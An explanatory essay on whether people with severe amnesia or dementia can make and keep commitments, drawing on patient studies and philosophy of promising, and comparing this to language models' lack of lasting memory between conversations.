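# Commitments made by people with severe memory loss, and what they show about language models

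## What do people with memory loss and language models each forget?

Amnesia is a severe loss of memory that follows brain damage, for instance from a head injury, an infection or an operation. Dementia is a wider decline in memory and other mental abilities. People with either condition still make plans and promises and tell others what matters to them, but an hour later they may not remember doing so. Clinicians, lawyers and families then have to decide whether the person could make a commitment at all, whether it still holds once forgotten, and who may insist on it. Philosophers study the same cases to find out how much human agency depends on memory. The cases are now also useful for thinking about large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. A model can write "I will check that tomorrow", but it retains nothing of the conversation afterwards unless other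 software saves it.

### Kinds of memory and of memory loss

Psychologists divide memory into several systems, largely because brain damage can destroy one and leave another intact. Working memory holds a little information, such as a phone number someone is about to dial, for as long as the person attends to it. Long-term memory holds everything that lasts longer. Park (2026), in *Position*, follows the usual division of long-term memory into explicit memory, which a person can call to mind, and implicit memory, which shows only in what the person does.

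Explicit memory has two main parts. Episodic memory is memory of particular events as one experienced them, such as one's own wedding. Semantic memory is memory of facts and meanings, without recall of when one learned them. It includes facts about oneself, such as where one was born, which most people know even though they don't remember being born. Procedural memory, which is implicit, consists of skills that build up slowly through practice, such as riding a bicycle.

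Prospective memory means remembering to carry out an intention at the right later time or event, such as posting a letter on the way to work, so it matters for keeping commitments. Glannon writes in *The Neuroethics of Memory* that working and prospective memory are necessary for rational and moral agency, and that both rely on episodic and semantic memory. Patients who lack episodic memory are a test of this strong claim.

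Doctors also classify amnesia by the period it affects. Retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories formed before the injury or illness, and anterograde amnesia is the inability to form lasting new ones after it. Many patients have both. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe on each side of the brain, is central to forming new explicit memories. Damage there can end episodic memory, while the amount of semantic memory that survives varies widely. *A consequence of failed sequential learning* (2026) discusses developmental amnesia, an unusual condition that occurs in children with hippocampal damage. These children remember events poorly but reach a normal IQ, so they must have learned a great many facts, which adults with dense amnesia can hardly do. This difference matters for commitments because one patient may come to know of a promise as a fact after hearing about it often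 enough, while another may need to be told every time.

K.C. (Kent Cochrane), one of three patients who recur throughout the literature, was a Canadian who suffered extensive brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981. *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) reports that he could not remember any experience from his life or imagine a future one, although he could still make choices about his future. He still knew facts about himself from before the accident, including his date of birth and that he had graduated from high school, but he had trouble learning new ones and underestimated his age by about ten years.

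In 1953, a surgeon treated Henry Molaison (H.M.) for epilepsy by removing much of the inner part of both temporal lobes. Afterward, he formed almost no lasting new memories. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) treats him as the leading example of how slowly a person learns new facts without a working hippocampus.

Clive Wearing, a British musician, lost most of his memories and nearly all ability to form new ones after a brain infection in 1985. He could still play the piano, and he kept a diary that has become famous. Craver and colleagues contrast Wearing's dramatic gestures and loud exclamations with K.C.'s calm, and suspect that Wearing's illness also weakened his impulse control.

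"Pure" amnesia, in which memory fails and everything else remains, is an idealisation. K.C.'s injury extended beyond the temporal lobes, and Craver and colleagues note that no study has found a temperament typical of amnesia. When one of these men did or failed to do something, his memory loss may not explain it.

Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, often begins much as amnesia does, with trouble retaining recent events. Over the years it also impairs language, reasoning and judgement, and many patients lose insight into their own condition, which clinicians call anosognosia. Glannon illustrates the contrast with a hypothetical trial of brain stimulation. A man with anterograde amnesia from hippocampal damage may have an intact prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that supports working memory, and so may be able to keep the facts in mind long enough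 to decide whether to take part. A patient with early Alzheimer's disease may already have lost some of that ability.

Amnesia like H.M.'s also differs from Alzheimer's disease in that it stays much the same for decades, so relatives can learn what to expect. A person with Alzheimer's may make a commitment in one year and face it in another with weaker reasoning and perhaps different wishes, so forgetting is only one of the reasons they might not keep it.

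### Intentions, promises and avowals

A commitment is the state of being settled on, or bound to, a course of action or an attitude. Memory loss affects three kinds of commitment differently.

An intention is a commitment to one's own future action that settles what to do. If a woman decides on Tuesday to visit her sister on Saturday, she has formed an intention. She stops weighing other plans for the weekend and starts looking up trains. She doesn't have to tell anyone, so if she forgets, there may be no one to remind her.

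A promise is a commitment to another person, who can then insist that it be kept or cancel it. Suppose the woman promises to drive her sister to the hospital on Saturday. Her sister can now count on the lift and complain if it doesn't come. She can also release the woman from the promise, for example by saying that she has found a taxi. The sister is likely to remember the promise too, so it doesn't depend on the woman's memory alone.

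In an avowal, a person states an attitude and stands behind it as their own, rather than merely reporting that they have it. A man might avow a wish by saying "I want to stay in this house." If he instead concluded from his old letters that he had always been fond of the house, as a biographer might, he would be reporting on himself. He may forget that he avowed the wish yesterday, but he can still say it today and mean it.

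### What a language model stores

A language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. What it learned from its training data is stored in its weights, which are numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model responds to any text. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when someone uses the model. The available text passes through the model's layers in order, and the model generates one token. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats. The internal activity of each pass normally disappears afterwards.

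The text of a conversation sits in the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can use to produce its next output. Suppose a user writes on Monday, "From now on, give me all temperatures in Celsius", and the model replies, "I will". Both sentences stay in the context for the rest of that conversation and can influence every answer. On Tuesday the user opens a new conversation. The weights have not changed, and the context contains neither the request nor the reply. Unless software has saved Monday's exchange and added it to the new context, the exchange cannot affect Tuesday's answers.

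External memory, such as notes, alarms, files or databases outside the head or the model, can supply the connection. In retrieval-augmented generation, a widespread technique, software searches a collection of passages for those closest in meaning to the user's latest question and copies the best matches into the model's context. Logan (2026), in *Continuum Memory Architectures for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, calls this the default way of supplying background knowledge to agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks using tools. Some developers add running summaries of earlier conversations, or "pinned" memories that the software inserts each time. Logan says these remain "strings in a prompt". The model receives them as more text, with the same status as anything the user has just typed.

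This is still generally true in 2026. Salehjahromi and colleagues state that ordinary use does not normally change a model's weights. They add that new information stays in the context or goes into an external store, and that a lasting change inside the model requires further training or direct editing.

A store can also return outdated information. Logan set up forty scenarios in which a user first gave a fact and later corrected it, then asked two systems what was currently true. One was a standard retrieval system, adjusted to favour recent entries. The other was Logan's own design, in which newer entries compete with older ones and each use of an entry changes how easily the system finds it later. Logan's design won 38 of the 40 comparisons, with one loss and one tie. The standard system often returned the outdated statement because its wording was closer to the question. The size of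 the gap proves little, because Logan devised the tests, used another language model to judge them, and does not disclose in detail how the winning system works. Still, the failure matters for commitments, because a search by similarity may return a plan that its owner has already cancelled.

Researchers disagree about which kind of human memory a language model's weights resemble. The theory of complementary learning systems holds that the cortex stores general knowledge and the hippocampus quickly records new events, so some of its adherents treat the weights as the counterpart of semantic memory. Park thinks they are closer to implicit memory, which holds skills and habits. Training changes the weights gradually, over a vast number of examples, and prediction errors drive each change. What the model learns is spread across much of the network, and the right prompt triggers it automatically.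 Park also points to models that apply knowledge correctly to one problem, then fail on a closely related problem that requires the same knowledge.

The point about training is stronger than the point about failures, because people also sometimes fail to apply what they know. Park concedes that a later success would settle nothing, since developers may have added the failed problem to the training data. The choice between the two views doesn't affect the study of commitments. On either view, the weights hold general knowledge and tendencies from before the conversation, and ordinary use adds no record of what the model produced yesterday.

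### Where the comparison with amnesia comes from

Language models are easily compared to people with severe memory loss, because both can have rich old knowledge, a limited present and no new lasting memories. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla who has also worked at OpenAI, popularised the comparison in June 2025 in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk to students and founders in San Francisco (Karpathy, 2025). He said that a new colleague learns over time how an organisation works, consolidating knowledge during sleep and developing expertise. Language models do not do this by themselves, he said, and so they have something like anterograde amnesia. He recommended two films about people with memory loss, *Memento* and *50 First Dates*, and described their main characters in machine terms: "their weights are fixed, and their context windows get wiped every single morning."

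Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, reproduces slightly earlier posts in which Karpathy compared a model to a coworker with anterograde amnesia. He called ChatGPT's Memory feature the first remedy he had seen, though a crude one. He wanted a more ambitious version, in which a model would write down general lessons about how to solve problems and consult them later. He also compared models to the hero of *Memento*, who relies on his notes, but said that models had not yet been given a notepad.

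*Nested Learning*, a 2025 conference paper from Google Research by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, uses anterograde amnesia to explain that existing models are static because information in the context never reaches the layers that hold long-term knowledge. Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* repeats the comparison for general readers. Both present it as a reason to build models that keep learning after their initial training. *Nested Learning* describes the condition as leaving existing memories intact, which fits H.M. better than K.C., who had also lost his memories of earlier experiences.

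In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) make the analogy more exact by assigning each part of a model an update frequency, the number of times it changes per unit of time. In a standard model, the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others in the context, changes with every new token, while the layers that store knowledge from training have a frequency of zero. They propose adding parts that change at intermediate speeds and a "sleep" phase, in which the model transfers recent knowledge from the faster parts to the slower ones and then trains on examples it has generated.

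Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) find a similar pattern in *A Definition of AGI*, which scores AI systems on ten abilities drawn from research on human intelligence, each worth ten points out of a hundred. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored nine for general knowledge and four for working memory. It scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to acquire and keep new information from recent experience, as GPT-4 had two years earlier. One of the tasks for this ability is to apply a user's rules and corrections consistently over time without a reminder, which is close to how a person uses prospective memory to keep a commitment. The scores date from October 2025 and do not cover later models.

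All of this work treats forgetting as a problem for learning. The closest Karpathy comes to discussing promises is his remark that it is hard to go to work or have relationships when one's memory is wiped every morning. The forgetful colleague in his talk never builds up expertise, but the talk doesn't mention anyone waiting for the colleague to do something he promised.

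## Does an agent need to remember its past in order to commit itself?

Many philosophers have thought that an agent who remembers nothing of its past cannot commit itself to anything. Someone who promises on Monday to do something on Friday has to understand that the promise will still bind them on Friday. Researchers can test whether that understanding depends on remembering particular events by studying people with amnesia.

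### Locke, Johnson and Nietzsche

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself the same thing at different times and places. He argued that consciousness gives people this ability, and that a person extends only as far into the past as his consciousness reaches. Locke used this notion of a person to assign actions to people, along with credit or blame. On his view, if a man cannot become conscious of having done something, the act is no more his than a stranger's would be. The same would apply to a promise he could not recall making.

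The eighteenth-century essayist Samuel Johnson thought that choice requires memory. He wrote in *The Rambler* that memory makes people moral agents. Without it, he argued, a creature could compare only the things in front of it, and so would act on the impulse of the moment.

In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Friedrich Nietzsche asks how nature could breed an animal that is able to promise. He regards forgetting as a healthy power that makes room in the mind for new things. Promising requires an opposing power, a "memory of the will", by which a person continues to will what he once willed, whatever else happens in the meantime. Someone who promises must also be able to foresee distant events and make his own conduct predictable. Nietzsche thought societies had instilled these abilities through a long history of painful punishments.

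A person might keep willing something long after forgetting the occasion on which they promised it, so a lack of episodic memory threatens agency more directly on Locke's view than on Nietzsche's.

Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher, raised an objection to Locke in 1785. He imagined an old general who remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged as a boy. When he was a young officer, he still remembered the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy. Later followers of Locke replied that a chain of overlapping memories is enough to make someone the same person. This solves the general's case but does little for someone with dense anterograde amnesia, who doesn't form the new lasting memories that such a chain requires.

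The philosopher Carl Craver pointed out in *A Preliminary Case for Amnesic Selves* (2012) that, if such views are right, a person with severe amnesia could neither make a commitment nor be owed one. Suppose a doctor promises K.C. that she will keep his records private. On a strict reading of Locke, the person she promised would no longer exist the next day, so she would owe the promise to nobody. Few relatives or doctors would accept this, but their reluctance doesn't show where the argument goes wrong.

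### Hoerl's argument

In *Memory, Amnesia, and the Past*, the philosopher Christoph Hoerl (1999) argues that episodic memory is necessary for a concept of time. He does not discuss promising, but if he is right, people without any episodic memories could not understand what they were doing when they made a promise.

Hoerl's argument starts from two ways of placing an event in time, which philosophers call the A-series and the B-series. The B-series orders events by date, or as earlier and later than one another, and this order never changes. The A-series orders them as past, present or future, and an event's place in it changes as time passes. People need the A-series to act. A professor may know all morning that a meeting begins at noon, but she gets up to go only when she believes that it is noon *now*. Hoerl says that having a concept of time means understanding what it is for an event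 to be past, present or future.

Hoerl then argues that this understanding affects what people do because they realise that some acts can be done only once, since the act changes the situation for good. A promise fits this description, although the example is not his. Once the woman from the previous section has promised her sister a lift, she can keep her word, break it or ask for release, but she can't go back to never having promised.

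Hoerl argues that general lessons from experience cannot teach anyone that an act can make a permanent difference. A child who has burned her hand learns to avoid fire. She may forget the incident and keep the lesson, but the lesson is about a kind of situation that can recur any number of times, so it can't teach her about acts that can't be repeated. To understand that an act can make a permanent difference, a person has to remember particular events as having made one. Hoerl concludes that a concept of time requires at least some episodic memories. He adds that people need them throughout their lives, not only when they first learn words such as "past".

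One piece of evidence comes from a 1911 experiment by the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède. He hid a pin between his fingers and pricked an amnesic patient as he took her hand. A few minutes later she had forgotten the incident, but it still changed her behaviour. She pulled her hand back when he reached for it, and when he asked why, she said only that people sometimes hide pins in their hands.

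Hoerl does not think all people with amnesia lack a concept of time. H.M. kept some memories from before his operation, and he understood that something was wrong. On three nights during a hospital stay, he rang for the nurse and apologetically asked where he was and how he had got there. Another patient, N.A., came to an examination with a question he couldn't recall. He searched his pockets and found a note to ask the doctor whether his memory was improving.

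On Hoerl's view, people who have lost every episodic memory should not understand time well. Hoerl cites three patients with near-complete loss who seemed not to understand their condition. One of them, Clive Wearing, insisted that he had just regained consciousness and grew anxious when anyone suggested that he had lost his memory. But these men had other brain damage that could have impaired their insight. Hoerl's view would be harder to defend if someone with no episodic memories turned out to understand time well.

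### What K.C. knew about time

Craver divides the general claim that agency needs memory into claims about particular abilities, then tests each ability in people with severe episodic amnesia. One clear case of such a person having an ability is enough to show that episodic memory isn't necessary for it. A patient who lacks the ability is weaker evidence that episodic memory is necessary, because few patients have amnesia without other impairments. In Washington University's *Those with episodic amnesia are not 'stuck in time'*, Craver objects that people who described these patients as stuck in time had never tested what the patients knew about time.

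K.C. was the natural person to test because he could recall no event from any part of his life. His reputation for being trapped in the present came partly from a conversation with Endel Tulving, the psychologist who introduced the term "episodic memory". When Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. paused for fifteen seconds and said he didn't know. He described his state of mind as blank, and compared it to being told to find a chair in a room with nothing in it.

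The psychologist Shayna Rosenbaum later asked K.C. a different set of questions, which Craver and colleagues print in full. He said that the future was events that had not happened yet, and that he could change it "by doing different things". He said that no one could change the past and that a murderer could not later undo the murder. He also put 10 of 15 events from his own life in the right order on a timeline. Four of the five he misplaced were ones he did not know about, such as accidents in which he had lost consciousness. He tended to place events too close together and too near the present.

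These answers are a problem for Hoerl's account, because K.C. distinguished between a fixed past and an open future, which on that account he should have been unable to do. Hoerl could reply that K.C. might have learned the right sentences about time before his accident since, as Hoerl points out, someone can learn that a sentence is true without understanding what it states. Craver and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and note that people blind from birth use visual metaphors competently.

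They therefore also had K.C. complete a standard questionnaire about his attitudes to the past, present and future. He scored in the first percentile for living for present pleasure, and his highest scores were for a positive view of his past and for orientation towards the future. Three other patients, D.G., D.A. and H.C., also scored at or below the low end of the normal range for living for present pleasure and for fatalism. Questionnaire answers are still only words, so tests in which people make choices provide more useful evidence.

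### Choosing between now and later

Most people would rather have $100 today than $100 next year. Psychologists call this delay discounting, and they measure it by offering smaller sums now against larger sums later until they find the amounts that a person values equally. A common model is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the later reward, D is the delay and V is what the reward is worth to the person now. A larger k means steeper discounting. If k is 0.1 per year, $2,000 in ten years is worth 2,000 / (1 + 1), or $1,000 today. If k is 0.9, it is worth only $200.

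In *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011) found that K.C. discounted future rewards systematically and within the range of the control participants. His curves for rewards of $100 and $2,000, with delays of up to ten years, were plotted alongside those of 18 controls and were statistically indistinguishable from those of people his age. If K.C. had been trapped in the present, he might have cared almost nothing for later rewards, which would give a very high k, or he might have ignored time altogether and always taken the larger sum, which would give a k of zero. He did neither. D.G., D.A. and H.C. also performed like their controls.

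A test of regret supports the same conclusion, but its meaning is less clear. Most people choose a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000. When both chances are divided by four, however, most prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. These choices are inconsistent under standard decision theory. If u(x) is the value a person puts on x dollars, the first choice implies that u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000), which is the opposite of the second choice.

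One explanation for this pattern, a version of the Allais paradox, is that people expect to regret turning down a sure thing and then losing. If expected regret could affect their choices only when they imagined that future moment, K.C. should not have shown the pattern. Craver, Cova and colleagues tested this prediction in *An Allais paradox without mental time travel* and found that K.C. was as susceptible as the controls. Either people can take future regret into account without imagining it, which would support Craver's view, or regret does not produce the paradox, in which case the result would not support it.

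In conversation, K.C. could explain regret and said that a person who felt it might try to make things right. He could not name a regret of his own, or one that his mother or Richard Nixon might have. So he knew in general that people try to repair wrongs, but he might not have been able to identify a promise he had broken and ought to make up for.

The discounting studies have other limits. They involve very few patients, and comparing one man with a range of controls can detect only large differences. The rewards were hypothetical, so nobody had to give up money and wait ten years. The studies also measure what a person prefers in one sitting, whereas a commitment has to last longer. They don't test whether an intention survives being forgotten.

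Imagining the future may also help people choose, even if they can choose without it. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice*, a study of older adults, describes earlier work in which healthy people became more willing to wait for a later reward after imagining how they would spend it, but people with amnesia did not. Verfaellie, Race and Keane suggest that if patients struggle to retrieve and recombine details, they may have difficulty thinking about the future in general terms as well as imagining scenes from their own lives. Someone with this difficulty might sincerely agree to help a friend move house without foreseeing that it will take all day.

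Remembering the past seems to make less difference to these choices. *A fragile effect* (Duff, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which participants recalled episodes from their lives before choosing between earlier and later rewards. In the first, recall reduced discounting of later rewards on one common measure but not on another. In the second, it made no significant difference compared with a counting task, and in the third it had no effect.

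K.C.'s results don't necessarily extend to dementia either. The review *Subjective Time in Dementia* reports that people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment discount future rewards more steeply when their memory for events and their ability to imagine the future are worse. Memory loss may not be the cause, since Alzheimer's disease also weakens reasoning and judgement.

Patients fail most clearly when they have to learn from experience which option is better. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws cards from several decks, some of which offer larger wins but lose money overall. Healthy players gradually learn to prefer the good decks. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that patients with hippocampal damage developed no preference for any deck, even with no delay between draws. K.C.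 could compare $100 now with $2,000 later because the experimenter had told him the amounts, whereas players of the gambling task have to discover the values by playing. People with amnesia may therefore be able to judge a commitment whose terms someone has just explained, but fail to learn from earlier disappointments that a commitment is a bad one.

### Other people and moral judgement

Besides grasping the future, a promisor has to understand that the other person will form expectations and rely on them. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel theory of mind. Some had proposed that it depends on episodic memory, because people might understand others by recalling their own experiences. In 2007, Rosenbaum and her colleagues gave theory of mind tests to K.C. and another amnesic patient, M.L., and both performed like healthy people. This result undermines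 the proposal, at least for the kinds of mental state that such tests cover.

Studies of moral judgement have produced less agreement. In *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia*, Craver, Keven and several co-authors (2016) gave people with hippocampal damage a standard set of moral dilemmas. Healthy people are more likely to refuse to harm one person for the sake of several others when they vividly imagine themselves in the situation. The patients also made moral judgements, and vivid descriptions swayed them in the same way. The researchers concluded that this effect does not come from episodic thought.

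In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found a difference between five men whose brain damage was confined to the hippocampus and eleven healthy men of similar age and intelligence. Each man read 50 short scenarios and said what he would do. In 13 of them, he had to decide whether to commit a terrible act to prevent something worse. In one, he was the captain of a damaged submarine with too little oxygen for everyone, and he could save his crew only by shooting a fatally wounded sailor.

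The patients accepted the harmful act in 33.8% of these cases, compared with 65.0% for the controls. The groups did not differ significantly on the other three types of scenario, which included everyday moral questions such as whether to keep the cash from a lost wallet. Both groups also rejected almost every selfish and cruel act, so the patients still had a sense of right and wrong.

The patients differed from the controls partly in how they reached their decisions. Controls felt averse to killing but weighed that feeling against the lives they would save, and many worked out a policy as they went along, such as accepting the sacrifice of someone who was already dying. Patients relied on a gut feeling about each case. They also said they did not usually picture the difficult scenes, and their skin showed stronger signs of emotional arousal throughout. The researchers think the patients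 could not visualise the later benefits well enough to offset their horror at the act.

The patients refused consistently, but unlike the controls, they did not report settling on a rule and applying it to later cases. A person who reacts afresh to each case may behave consistently without being committed to a principle.

Hunsberger, Keane and Verfaellie (2021), in *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, returned to the question because earlier findings on amnesia had conflicted. They note that theories of moral judgement imply several ways episodic processes could affect how people judge moral dilemmas. Someone might vividly picture the harm, for example, or the people it would save, and these images would favour opposite judgements. Each study had so few patients that differences in their injuries or in the wording of the dilemmas could also explain the conflict. None of this supports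 the claim that people without normal episodic memory cannot make moral judgements.

Moral knowledge also survives in some people with dementia. The systematic review *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* describes a study that compared 26 people with Alzheimer's disease, 26 with frontotemporal dementia (which mainly affects the front and sides of the brain) and 26 healthy people. All three groups knew moral norms and could judge dilemmas that did not involve harming someone directly. The people with frontotemporal dementia had trouble with quick, emotional moral judgements, although their disease does not primarily affect memory. This suggests that memory loss is a poor guide to whether a patient can still make moral decisions.

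### Character and self-knowledge

A person who commits himself to something usually has some idea of what he is like, including whether he tends to keep his word. K.C. had a stable character after his accident, but it was a new one. Before the accident he worked for rock bands, drank, and took risks on motorcycles, but afterward he became quiet and content. When Tulving asked him to describe his personality, K.C. described the man he had become. He must have learned this after the accident, although he could not recall anything he had done since then.

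This is good evidence that people can know themselves without episodic memory. It also means that when K.C. said what he wanted or how he liked to live, he was not simply repeating what had been true of him at thirty. But he learned new facts with difficulty, so he must have needed a long time to learn about his new character. Such slow learning would be of little use for remembering a promise he had made that morning.

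Other people with hippocampal damage may change in ways that affect their commitments. McCormick and colleagues asked relatives of their five patients to rate them before and after the illness. The largest average change was a tendency to become overwhelmed, followed by dependence on others. Relatives also reported less initiative. The researchers suggest that a patient who is aware of his memory loss may lack initiative because he can't remember what he was supposed to start. This could look like indifference to an observer, even if the patient cares a great deal.

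### People who never had normal episodic memory

K.C. was thirty when he lost his episodic memory. Someone could therefore reply that people need episodic memory to acquire a concept of time, a sense of other minds and a concern for the future, but not to keep them. This claim is weaker than Hoerl's, since he holds that the need is lifelong. It would still explain all of K.C.'s results, because he had three decades of ordinary experience before the loss.

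Developmental amnesia is the best available test of whether people need normal episodic memory in childhood to learn to value the future. Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues described three young people with this condition in 1997. The best known, Jon, had suffered hippocampal damage around the time of his birth. He had great trouble remembering the events of his day, yet he learned to speak and read and went to an ordinary school. H.C., who took part in the discounting studies, also has developmental amnesia. Her choices did not differ from those of the controls, which suggests that people can learn to value the future without normal episodic memory.

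So at least one of these abilities can develop without normal episodic memory. The test does not rule out a weaker version of the reply, because people with developmental amnesia usually remember some events. Hoerl's argument requires only a few such memories, which may be enough for a child to learn that some things cannot be undone. A young brain may also reorganise after an injury in ways that an adult's cannot.

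Some studies have found that people with developmental amnesia have difficulty imagining their future, as K.C. did, while others have found that they can imagine new scenes fairly well. If a patient's imagination is intact, her normal choices cannot show that people can choose normally without imagination. Studying someone who had never had an episodic memory would settle the question, but it would be hard to tell such a person apart from someone who had a few such memories and could not report them.

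### Whether episodic memory exists to support commitments

In *Why do we remember?* (2018), Johannes Mahr and Gergely Csibra propose that the function of episodic memory is to let people justify claims about the past to one another. Promises, debts and agreements depend on events that leave no physical trace, so people often disagree about what happened. Someone who can say "I was there, and you promised" has an authority that someone who merely believes the promise was made does not. On this account, episodic memory helps to ground social commitments by supplying the evidence people use to hold each other to them.

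The proposal is compatible with K.C.'s results. It implies that a person without episodic memory has difficulty proving or disputing a commitment, not necessarily making one. If an acquaintance had falsely claimed that K.C. had promised to lend him money, K.C. could not have contradicted him from memory.

Other researchers have questioned whether this is what episodic memory is for. One alternative is that it originally tracked progress towards short-term goals, such as which steps of a task a person had completed, and that people later used it to track what they owed each other. The fact that it now supports commitments would not show that it evolved to do so. One proposed test is to ask people to list everything they remember from each of the last few days. If episodic memory favours commitments, people should remember events that created commitments better than other events that mattered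 to them equally.

Another criticism is that memories carry less authority than they seem to. When people remember an event, they partly reconstruct it from general knowledge and from what others have told them, but the whole memory feels like something they experienced. A woman may correctly remember that her brother promised to repay her, but wrongly think she heard him say every detail she remembers. Her memory gives her a reason to hold him to his word, but a weaker one than it seems to her.

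Memory also affects whether people keep trusting those who have let them down. FeldmanHall (2020) reports evidence that people may need detailed episodic memories of an earlier exchange to decide whether to deal with the same person again. Someone with amnesia might therefore accept one promise after another from a person who never keeps them. Some wariness can survive without such a memory, as when Claparède's patient pulled her hand away from the man who had pricked her. But she could not say what he had done, so she had no grounds to complain to him or warn anyone else.

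## Can someone who will soon forget give a valid promise or consent?

K.C. and patients like him understand that the future is open and that other people form expectations, so they can understand what a promise is. But they will forget any promise they make, perhaps within minutes, which might make it worthless from the start.

A promise can be valid even if the person who made it later cannot keep it, because its validity depends on the circumstances when it is made. If a woman promises on Monday to drive her sister to hospital on Saturday and breaks her leg on Wednesday, her promise was still valid. But nobody could have foreseen the broken leg, whereas everyone who knows a person with severe amnesia can predict that he will forget his promise, and often he can predict it himself.

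### "I'll ring you at six"

Suppose a man with amnesia as severe as H.M.'s tells his daughter at noon, "I'll ring you at six." He can use a telephone and remembers her number from before his illness, but by half past twelve he will have forgotten the conversation.

John Searle gave the standard analysis of promising in *Speech Acts* (1969). In a sincere promise, the speaker says he will do something that he believes the hearer would like him to do and that he isn't obviously going to do anyway. He intends to do it, and he intends his words to place him under an obligation to do it. Searle considered the second intention the essential condition. He didn't list ability as a separate condition because he thought that anyone who intends to do something already believes it possible. *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic* (1985), which he wrote with Daniel Vanderveken, adds the condition that a person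 who promises presupposes he can do what he promises. If he can't, his promise is defective, although he may still have made one.

Expected forgetting doesn't affect most of these conditions. At noon the man is talking about his own future act, his daughter wants the call, and he means to put himself under an obligation. The ability condition is harder to meet, because without any reminder he won't know at six that she is waiting. He might call her then because he feels like talking, but that would be a coincidence. If he knows this about himself, his lack of ability also undermines his intention to call, since he can hope to do it but can hardly be settled on it.

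He could keep his promise with the help of an alarm set for six and a note beside the telephone that reads, "Ring Anna. You promised at lunch." He will still have forgotten the promise by half past twelve, but the alarm and the note, if they work, will prompt him to ring. Because he knows this at noon, he can also intend to keep the promise. He must set the alarm before he forgets why he needs it. If he promises but doesn't bother to set it, his daughter has reason to doubt that he means it, though she wouldn't if his memory were normal.

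In a third version, there is no alarm, but his wife agrees to remind him at six. Again he can keep his promise without remembering any better, but now his ability to keep it depends on another person. If she goes out at five and forgets about the call, he can no longer keep it, although nothing about him has changed. It would be more accurate for him to say, "If Mary reminds me, I'll ring."

Whether someone has the ability that a promise requires thus depends partly on what he can rely on in his surroundings at the time. People with good memories depend on their surroundings too. A woman who promises to be at the airport at five in the morning may be unable to wake up without an alarm clock, and no one thinks that this makes her promise invalid.

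### Promising without the intention or the ability

The man with no reminder is still a hard case. He may lack the intention that Searle requires of a sincere promise, but an insincere promise can bind the speaker too. Searle allowed for this by weakening that requirement so that the speaker only has to take responsibility for having the intention, whether or not he has it.

In *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, Liberman (2020) builds a theory on a similar thought. She argues that a promise expresses a resolution, meaning an intention the speaker will not abandon out of laziness or for a better offer. The resolution is conditional on the other person's acceptance. She also argues that anyone who publicly expresses a state of mind has to act as that state would require, even if he is not in it. So if the man says he will ring and his daughter accepts, he has an obligation to ring,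 however unsettled his mind was when he spoke.

Other theories make his obligation depend more on what his daughter believes. According to T. M. Scanlon, breaking a promise is wrong because the speaker has led someone to expect something. A daughter who knows about the amnesia, and sees no alarm, may expect nothing. It is then hard to explain, on Scanlon's view, why her father would owe her a call. Liberman regards such results as a serious fault, because people should not escape their promises just by being known as unreliable. In her example, a friend who never repays loans promises to repay this one. The lender doesn't believe him, but he still owes the money because of his promise.

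The friend differs from the patient in one important way, since he could repay the money if he tried. The patient without a reminder cannot try, because at six he will not know that there is anything to try. Liberman's theory can accommodate this. The obligation it explains holds only "all else being equal" and may be quite weak, so a promise can be valid when the speaker has a good excuse for not keeping it. (Whether forgetting is such an excuse is a separate matter.)

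She admits that she can't fully defend her claim that people who express a resolution are bound by it even if they don't have it. Her main argument is that listeners can't read minds, so they have to be able to take what people say at face value. The daughter has unusually good information about what her father will remember at six, but she can still take him at his word about what he has resolved at noon.

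Liberman does require a promisor to recognise that he is making a promise. The man on the telephone easily meets this requirement. A woman with advanced dementia who answers "I promise" to every request out of politeness may not. If she doesn't realise she is making a promise, it fails for that reason, and would fail even if she remembered saying the words.

An old argument holds that foreseeable obstacles should make no difference. Thomas Hobbes, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), held that when each side of an agreement has to trust the other, fear of the other side's failure can cancel the agreement only if the fear arises from something new. His reason was that what did not stop a person from promising should not stop him from performing. Suppose the daughter promises in return to stay at home for the call. She knew about her father's amnesia when she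 agreed, so on Hobbes's principle she can't give it an hour later as her reason for going out. The principle applies to what she owes her father and doesn't make him any more able to ring.

### Patients who do not know that they forget

So far the man has known about his memory loss, as H.M. did. KPBS's *The Battle Over One Of The Most Studied Brains In Science* includes a 1992 recording in which a researcher asks H.M. what he does on a typical day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He replies that he doesn't remember things, and he can't say what he did the day before or even that morning.

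Many patients, apparently including Clive Wearing, lack this insight. In Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking and poor nutrition, patients often deny that anything is wrong and fill the gaps with false memories they believe. Some people with amnesia know that they forget and others don't, which suggests that memory loss alone does not cause the unawareness. Damage elsewhere in the brain, especially in the frontal lobes, seems to contribute.

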